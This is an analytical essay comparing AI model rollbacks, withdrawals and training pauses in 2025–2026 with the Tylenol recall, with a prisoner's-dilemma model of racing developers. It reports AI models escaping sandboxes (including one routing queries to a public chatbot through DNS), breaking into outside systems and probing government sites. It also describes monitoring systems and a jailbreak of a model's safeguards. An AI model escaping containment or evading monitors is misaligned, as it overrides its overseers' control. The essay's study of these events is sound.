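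OpenAI released and withdrew the GPT‑4o update in about five days, roughly the time Johnson & Johnson took from hearing of the first deaths to announcing a national recall. Johnson & Johnson still had to collect most of its bottles after that, while OpenAI had finished. OpenAI spent most of the five days releasing the update, watching it and deciding what to do. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so even this quick reversal came after many conversations.

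OpenAI did not say what the rollback cost, but the direct cost was probably small, because ChatGPT kept running and customers had used the replacement model the week before. A company in that position should be willing to roll back on weak evidence. For example, if the reversal costs $1 million and a scandal over a user's death would cost $500 million in claims and lost business, the rollback pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the scandal by more than 0.2 percentage points. The comparable threshold for the 1982 Tylenol recall was about 4 points. The rollback seems to have been voluntary, since OpenAI's account mentions no request from a regulator. However, it is poor evidence of how the company would treat a product that it could not replace overnight.

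The larger cost may come from OpenAI's new rules for itself. It promised to block future launches over problems such as sycophancy or hallucination, even when they are hard to measure and A/B tests look good. If it keeps that promise, some profitable updates will reach customers late or not at all.

The flattery was easy to see in screenshots, but its effects are much harder to trace than those of cyanide. A person who stops taking medication, for example, may have several reasons. Georgetown Law describes cases from a New York Times investigation in which ChatGPT encouraged delusions, including that of a man with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia who died after charging at police officers with a knife. Georgetown Law does not say which version of the model they used. OpenAI may therefore have faced little risk of liability for any particular injury, and public complaints probably did more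 than that risk to hurry the rollback.

Georgetown Law also asks how OpenAI told users that they had received sycophantic answers. A drug recall warns people who already have the product at home. OpenAI published two explanations on its website, but someone who had acted on the model's encouragement might never have seen them. The rollback also did not eliminate sycophancy. Georgetown Law quotes Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher, who said that fully addressing it would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

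### GPT-4o retired, restored and retired again

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. The company was replacing old products, not responding to a danger. Career coach Said Kaymakci, who had built new workflows around ChatGPT, complained in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025) that professionals woke up to find their systems broken without warning.

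OpenAI changed course within 24 hours and gave subscribers access to GPT-4o again because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of them had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model. Others had grown attached to GPT-4o, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for its people-pleasing style.

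In 1982, Tylenol's customers stopped buying even the tablets, which nobody had poisoned, and this made the recall cheaper. GPT-4o's customers, however, fought to keep the product, and some apparently wanted it for a milder form of the trait that OpenAI had rolled back in April. Some of SmithKline's customers likewise still wanted Contac in capsules in 1986, despite the tampering.

OpenAI had little reason to resist its customers in August, since restoring the old model only used some computing capacity and caused some inconvenience. It might have held out if it could have pointed to a danger. But many of the same people would probably still have protested, and a firm whose subscribers can cancel at any time has to take that seriously. OpenAI also had a substitute ready that it considered better, but customers' opinion of the substitute evidently matters too.

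On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did so. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates how many people were attached to the model, because free users could not choose it. In a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% can still be several hundred thousand people, but they were too few to threaten much revenue.

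The company also removed the model in stages. Outside programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers kept it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks. OpenAI retired the model voluntarily but cited low usage and better replacements, much as Johnson & Johnson cited falling demand as a reason for ending its talc sales. If OpenAI had thought the model too dangerous to offer, it would have had no good reason to leave it in the API.

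### June 2026: the government makes Anthropic withdraw two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

Anthropic voluntarily reversed one decision about Fable within two days. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that the model had been giving weaker help with some requests, including work on developing the most advanced language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, the company agreed to make the restriction visible and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). It kept both the restriction and the model.

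At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department in the form of an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic needed a license before it could give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone late that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

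The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Prompted by them, the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit.

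On the night of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass. It also said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of advanced models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the other models it had tested, so competitors and officials could check the claim.

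The government's case is harder to judge. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had not published the letter by the time of Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. An official could fairly reply that the government should act on a reported weakness before it leads to a cyberattack.

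On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. It was available first on Anthropic's own services and later through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. By 1 July Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Without the controls, the company would presumably have kept Fable online while it built the classifier. That would have been reasonable if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic said, but risky if it was more serious.

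The company and the government had the opposite disagreement in 1982, when Burke wanted a national recall and the FDA advised against it. Poisoned Tylenol had killed seven people, whereas Anthropic knew of no harm from the Fable bypass. Anthropic might have been able to trace any harm, because it required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days. Those records can link an answer to the account that received it, while a lot number shows only where a bottle came from.

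Anthropic did not publish an estimate of the revenue it lost. Customers could use Opus 4.8 instead and had been using Fable for only three days, so few could have come to depend on it. The company still lost almost three weeks of sales of its best model just after launching it, while rivals were free to sell theirs. Anthropic did not choose that loss, so the case is weak evidence of how much a developer would give up voluntarily.

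### Halts under the threat of an order

The order probably influenced other developers. On 26 June OpenAI showed its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to delay the general launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues that such cooperation is voluntary in name only. By its own terms, an executive order of 2 June did not authorize mandatory licensing, but OpenAI had already seen what happened to Anthropic when it received its request. Conner accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in a similar way. He worries more that officials can use this power against companies they dislike, and the administration was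 already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's designation as a "supply chain risk". In *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 *Lawfare* article, Conner noted that the government had still not published its framework for releasing models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Anthropic lost two models for most of a month over a weakness that it repaired with a classifier. Developers can therefore expect to lose more money than before by waiting for an order, which gives them a reason to restrict a model they have doubts about early, perhaps after a phone call from an official. It will then be as hard to tell which of these halts were voluntary as it is with drug recalls.

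### Hoque's argument that AI cannot be recalled like a drug

In March 2026 the entrepreneur and author Faisal Hoque argued in Fast Company's *You can’t recall AI like a defective drug* that governments and companies are wrong to copy the drug industry's approach of testing a product, releasing it, monitoring it and pulling it back if something goes wrong. Hoque gives three reasons:

- **Cost of entry.** A new drug costs $1.1 billion on average to bring to market, so regulators have a limited number of companies to watch. People can build capable AI models for far less and adapt them on ordinary computers.
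- **Copying.** A drug is a physical object that someone has to manufacture and ship. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost.
- **Speed.** Drugs go through years of trials, while AI companies release new models every few weeks or months.

Of Hoque's claims, the one about copying bears most directly on recalls. It is right about open-weight models but wrong about the hosted models that OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew. OpenAI moved all GPT-4o traffic to an earlier version in about a day, and Anthropic cut off every Fable user in an evening, both faster than any drug company could recall every package of a drug.

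Hoque anticipates part of this objection. Even a hosted model is vulnerable to distillation, in which another developer trains its own model on the first one's answers. Anthropic had disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Withdrawing a model doesn't undo distillation that has already happened, and a longer delay allows more of it. This hardly mattered for the GPT-4o update, since few developers would want to copy its fault.

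It matters much more for dangerous abilities. Anthropic found in its own tests that Kimi and other models could do what the government feared from Fable, which gives Hoque's side some unexpected support. The tests don't show that the ability came from distillation. But if several models share an ability, withdrawing one leaves the ability available in the others. The Tylenol recall had a similar limit, since a poisoner could still have put poison in Anacin-3 capsules.

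The cost of entry is a weaker objection for the most advanced models. Conner counts only three American companies with a clear lead, and the Commerce Department easily found the one it was looking for. The objection is stronger for smaller models, which may have thousands of developers and no one who knows them all.

Fast software updates let OpenAI reverse the flattering update within days, but they had also delivered it to nearly all its users in about a day, when only a small test group had tried it. The poisoned Tylenol lots had taken months to get from the factory to shops. A slower release, starting with a few million people, would have done OpenAI little harm and exposed far fewer users to the flattery.

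Hoque also stresses that some harm is irreversible, so a recall comes too late to undo it. The same is true of drugs. The 1982 recall came too late for all seven victims and could protect only other people. Withdrawing a hosted model can also protect people it has not yet harmed. For an open-weight model, the developer has to rely almost entirely on testing before release, and OpenAI's tests in April 2025 missed a fault that users noticed over a weekend.

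## 2026: AI developers pausing their own training

OpenAI announced two training pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026. Most customers never notice such a pause because it happens inside the company before release, whereas withdrawing a released model takes away something they are using. The main drawback is lost time, because a developer that stops training for a month will probably release its next model later, while its rivals keep working on theirs.

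### The pause announced in August

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed its research projects one at a time and restarted those it considered safe.

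On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It cited the July break-in and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, a danger level in the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework.

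OpenAI did not announce a stop to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. But some work stopped for more than two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while OpenAI used smaller runs to test how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many jobs involving Astra also stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure environments.

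Before restarting, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research systems and extended its monitoring. Detectors now read a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The investigators rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) pointed out that research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning is an unreliable guide to a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

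OpenAI had already paused work with a model on a smaller scale. In a post of 20 July, it described a new model that could work toward a goal for a long time and often kept looking for ways out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it ran. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user instead. The company paused its staff's access to the new model, then partly restored it.

### The pause of September

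*What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes how an OpenAI research model got out of its sandbox on 20 September. The model was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. It found that it could still reach the service that turns website names into network addresses, and used that service to pass questions to a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France. After getting the right answer, it sent 18 more questions, but it never identified the author. Most of the 18 passed on clues from the task, while four asked for help with searching, opening web pages or escaping the sandbox by a different route.

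OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, five times the 30 minutes OpenAI had announced a month earlier for its most serious alerts.

The company stopped that run first. It later decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Inference means running a trained model, so this pause covered much more than the one in August. OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI's incident report gave the escape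 of 20 September as the reason for the pause, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* noted, though news reports connected the pause to the disclosure about the websites.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The full pause was probably shorter than those 11 days, because the company stopped the other work only after stopping the first run.

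Before restarting, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming (attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses). It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run. The reward signal had already penalized the escape correctly, so more of the same training might not have fixed the behavior.

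OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which followed on 23 October, describes a new offline environment and how the company used its strongest models to attack it. Those models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. A central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would not have helped much in September, when most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports a more relevant change in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), which is that a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

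OpenAI decided for itself when it had met its conditions. Zinner asks whether the company that lost control of a model should be the only one to judge when to try again. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, regards such escapes as ordinary engineering problems, but he also welcomes outside auditors. Zinner notes that it is still unsettled whether auditors would see the evidence before the restart or only afterward. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documents "should be required" before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. A company that sets this requirement for itself can also waive it when it is in a hurry.

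### What the pauses cost

OpenAI has not given a dollar cost for either pause. In August it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". Both descriptions come from the company, which benefits if people believe it gave up a lot for safety.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring requires roughly 20% of the computing used by the models being monitored, the only published figure for these costs. If the company spends $100 million running models under this system, monitoring adds about $20 million. This expense continues after the pause ends. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

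The delay to products seems to have been modest. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, less than four weeks after it announced the August pause. By then it was short of computing power and had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. If the shortage lasted, a pause in training later that month could have freed some computers to serve customers, making the pause cheaper. OpenAI has not reported using computers this way, and red-teaming probably used some of the spare capacity.

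### Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them, whatever its rivals did. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might then be less safe than if the careful developer had continued.

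The argument has some force, particularly if a pause would last many months. A promise that a company would break under pressure also falsely reassures the public, and withdrawing it in advance is more honest. But every developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and then none of them pauses. Anthropic also removed the commitment that would have mattered most in a crisis, since a company hardly needs a promise to make it pause when it has nothing to lose by pausing.

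In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers objected that Anthropic warned about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the dropped commitments. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. It is unlikely that all of them wanted Anthropic to pause. Some probably objected mainly because the company's actions didn't match its warnings.

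OpenAI has come to a similar view about stopping alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes its November argument that a developer can lose ground to competitors if it holds back by itself, which OpenAI had done twice by then.

### Why each firm might keep going

Companies can all want to stop and still not do it. Suppose two equally large AI developers, A and B, find that their newest models can escape from test environments, and that fixing this would take a three-month pause in training.

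If neither company stops, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each company $20 billion in claims, lost customers and new restrictions, so each expects to lose $4 billion. If both stop, the chance falls to 5% and the expected loss to $1 billion, but late products cost each company another $1 billion. If only one stops, the chance is 12.5%, and each company expects to lose $2.5 billion from a disaster. The one that stopped also loses $1 billion from late products and $3 billion in business to its rival.

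| Expected result, in billions of dollars | B keeps training | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps training** | A −4, B −4 | A +0.5, B −6.5 |
| **A stops** | A −6.5, B +0.5 | A −2, B −2 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each loses $2 billion if both stop and $4 billion if both continue, so both prefer a joint stop to a race. But if B continues, A loses $6.5 billion by stopping and only $4 billion by continuing. If B stops, A loses $2 billion by stopping too and gains $0.5 billion by continuing. A therefore does better by continuing to train, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both continue and lose $4 billion each.

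Whether A should stop alone depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Stopping alone for three months costs A $4 billion in late products and lost business, and it lowers A's expected loss from a disaster by only $1.5 billion. If the repair took two weeks, reduced the danger by just as much, and cost A proportionately less, the pause would cost about $0.6 billion and still save $1.5 billion, so A should stop even if B does not. With these numbers, A would stop alone for any repair that took less than about five weeks. A single firm makes the same comparison before a recall, but here the cost also includes business lost to rivals.

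A promise between the two companies would not solve the problem, because each could gain $2.5 billion by breaking it while the other kept it. A guaranteed penalty of more than $2.5 billion for continuing would make stopping the better choice for both, but someone would have to be able to detect violations and collect the penalty.

The example leaves out people outside the two companies, who would bear much of the harm from a disaster and have the strongest interest in a joint stop. It also has only two developers. With ten, A's own pause would remove less of the total risk, and the agreement would be harder to police.

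Lost business is also harder to recover in AI than it was for Johnson & Johnson, which had regained most of Tylenol's market share a year after the 1982 recall. Developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones, so a short delay might put a company further behind with each generation. Nobody has measured this effect well, and a company that falls behind can learn from what its rivals publish.

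### Calls for limits on everyone

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down together, and the letter did not commit their employers to stop.

By September, company heads were making similar requests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman supported him. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, wrote that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, though getting them to agree might be hard. Axios ran a story by Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) headlined *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

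Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation in November that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. A 60-day wait is more than five times as long as OpenAI's September pause, and a company in the invented example would not adopt it alone.

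Altman and Brockman proposed something different on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) described these as limits on how smart superintelligence gets.

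Developers would need a common measure to know when a model has reached a limit. Pachocki suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses the logarithm of this score, known as the loss, and measures it on private computer code kept out of training. A lower loss means better prediction. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76.

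Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised two objections on 4 December. Each company tests its models on its own code, so a loss of 0.76 at one company is not equivalent to the same figure at another. The loss also does not reflect changes made after pretraining. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. If an agreement limited only the loss, companies could keep improving their models through reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous.

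These objections are serious because a joint stop depends on whether each company can tell that the others have kept to it. Kaplan proposed evaluators working inside the companies. OpenAI's November essays did not name an outside body to check the scores, so each company would in effect grade itself.

American competition law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The kind of law Amodei wants would largely avoid this problem, since companies would be obeying the government rather than a private agreement.

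The government was reluctant to provide one in September. President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He has a point, since Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for evaluators and withstand long waits more easily than a new competitor can. But rules that favor large companies can still reduce the danger, and the plan would delay Anthropic's own models too.

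### The request to pause cryptography research

While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the government. The New York Times reported that in December the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting the most sensitive American networks, asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would be limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

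On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings, were withholding the methods and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The NSA asked both companies at once, so neither would have had to stop while the other continued. That removed part of the competitive problem, and it makes the lack of an announced pause more telling than if the NSA had asked only one company. But the companies may have agreed to limits they did not publish, and they could reasonably worry about developers the NSA had not asked. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026),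 supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. If others are likely to find the same weaknesses, a pause also gives defenders less time to prepare.

### How to read OpenAI's pauses

A favorable reading is that OpenAI paused training of its own accord. No law or order required it to stop in August or September, and the president opposed slowing down. It also did not wait for its rivals. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, too, had broken into outside systems, but neither appears to have announced a similar training pause. In September OpenAI stopped nearly all advanced work on its best models over an escape that harmed nobody, and it discarded a training run, whereas Johnson & Johnson made its national recall after seven deaths.

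OpenAI was under pressure all the same. Members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill by the time Rep. Lieu's office published *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), and the Senate had begun to investigate the July break-in before the September pause. Employees had resigned and former researchers were issuing public warnings. The government had also forced Anthropic to withdraw two released models in June. OpenAI had reason to fear much tougher treatment if another break-in happened after it had seen the warning signs.

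A less favorable reading is that the company pauses only briefly, and only when the delay does it little harm. The August pause in reinforcement learning lasted two weeks and the September one lasted 11 days at most. OpenAI kept selling its products throughout, and Astra came out soon after the first pause. The repairs also had commercial value, because a business that buys an AI agent does not want it breaking into other companies' computers. Albergotti (2026) argued in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that "Safety is the product", because OpenAI will not last long if what it builds is unreliable.

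The two readings are compatible, and the second fits the timing better. In the invented example, a company acting purely in its own interest stops alone for two weeks but not for three months. Both of OpenAI's pauses are short enough to fit that pattern. They show that a developer will accept some delay without a promise from its rivals, which it would not do in a simple prisoner's dilemma. The pauses are only weak evidence that a developer would accept a delay long enough to lose its place among the leaders.

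Commentators do not seem to have made much of the Tylenol comparison. Albergotti, writing the day after the August announcement, compared the news with science fiction and did not mention the recall. OpenAI looked to aviation and nuclear power when it described the safety documents it wanted. Those industries may be the better model for a training pause, since an airline grounds its planes to prevent the next accident, while Johnson & Johnson recalled a product that had already killed people. But regulators can order airlines and nuclear plants to stop operating.

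The run that OpenAI put on hold in August could provide better evidence than either completed pause. It was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run, so delaying it was probably expensive. OpenAI set no date for starting it. If the hold lasted several months while rivals trained models of similar size, it would be hard to attribute it to the low cost of a short delay.
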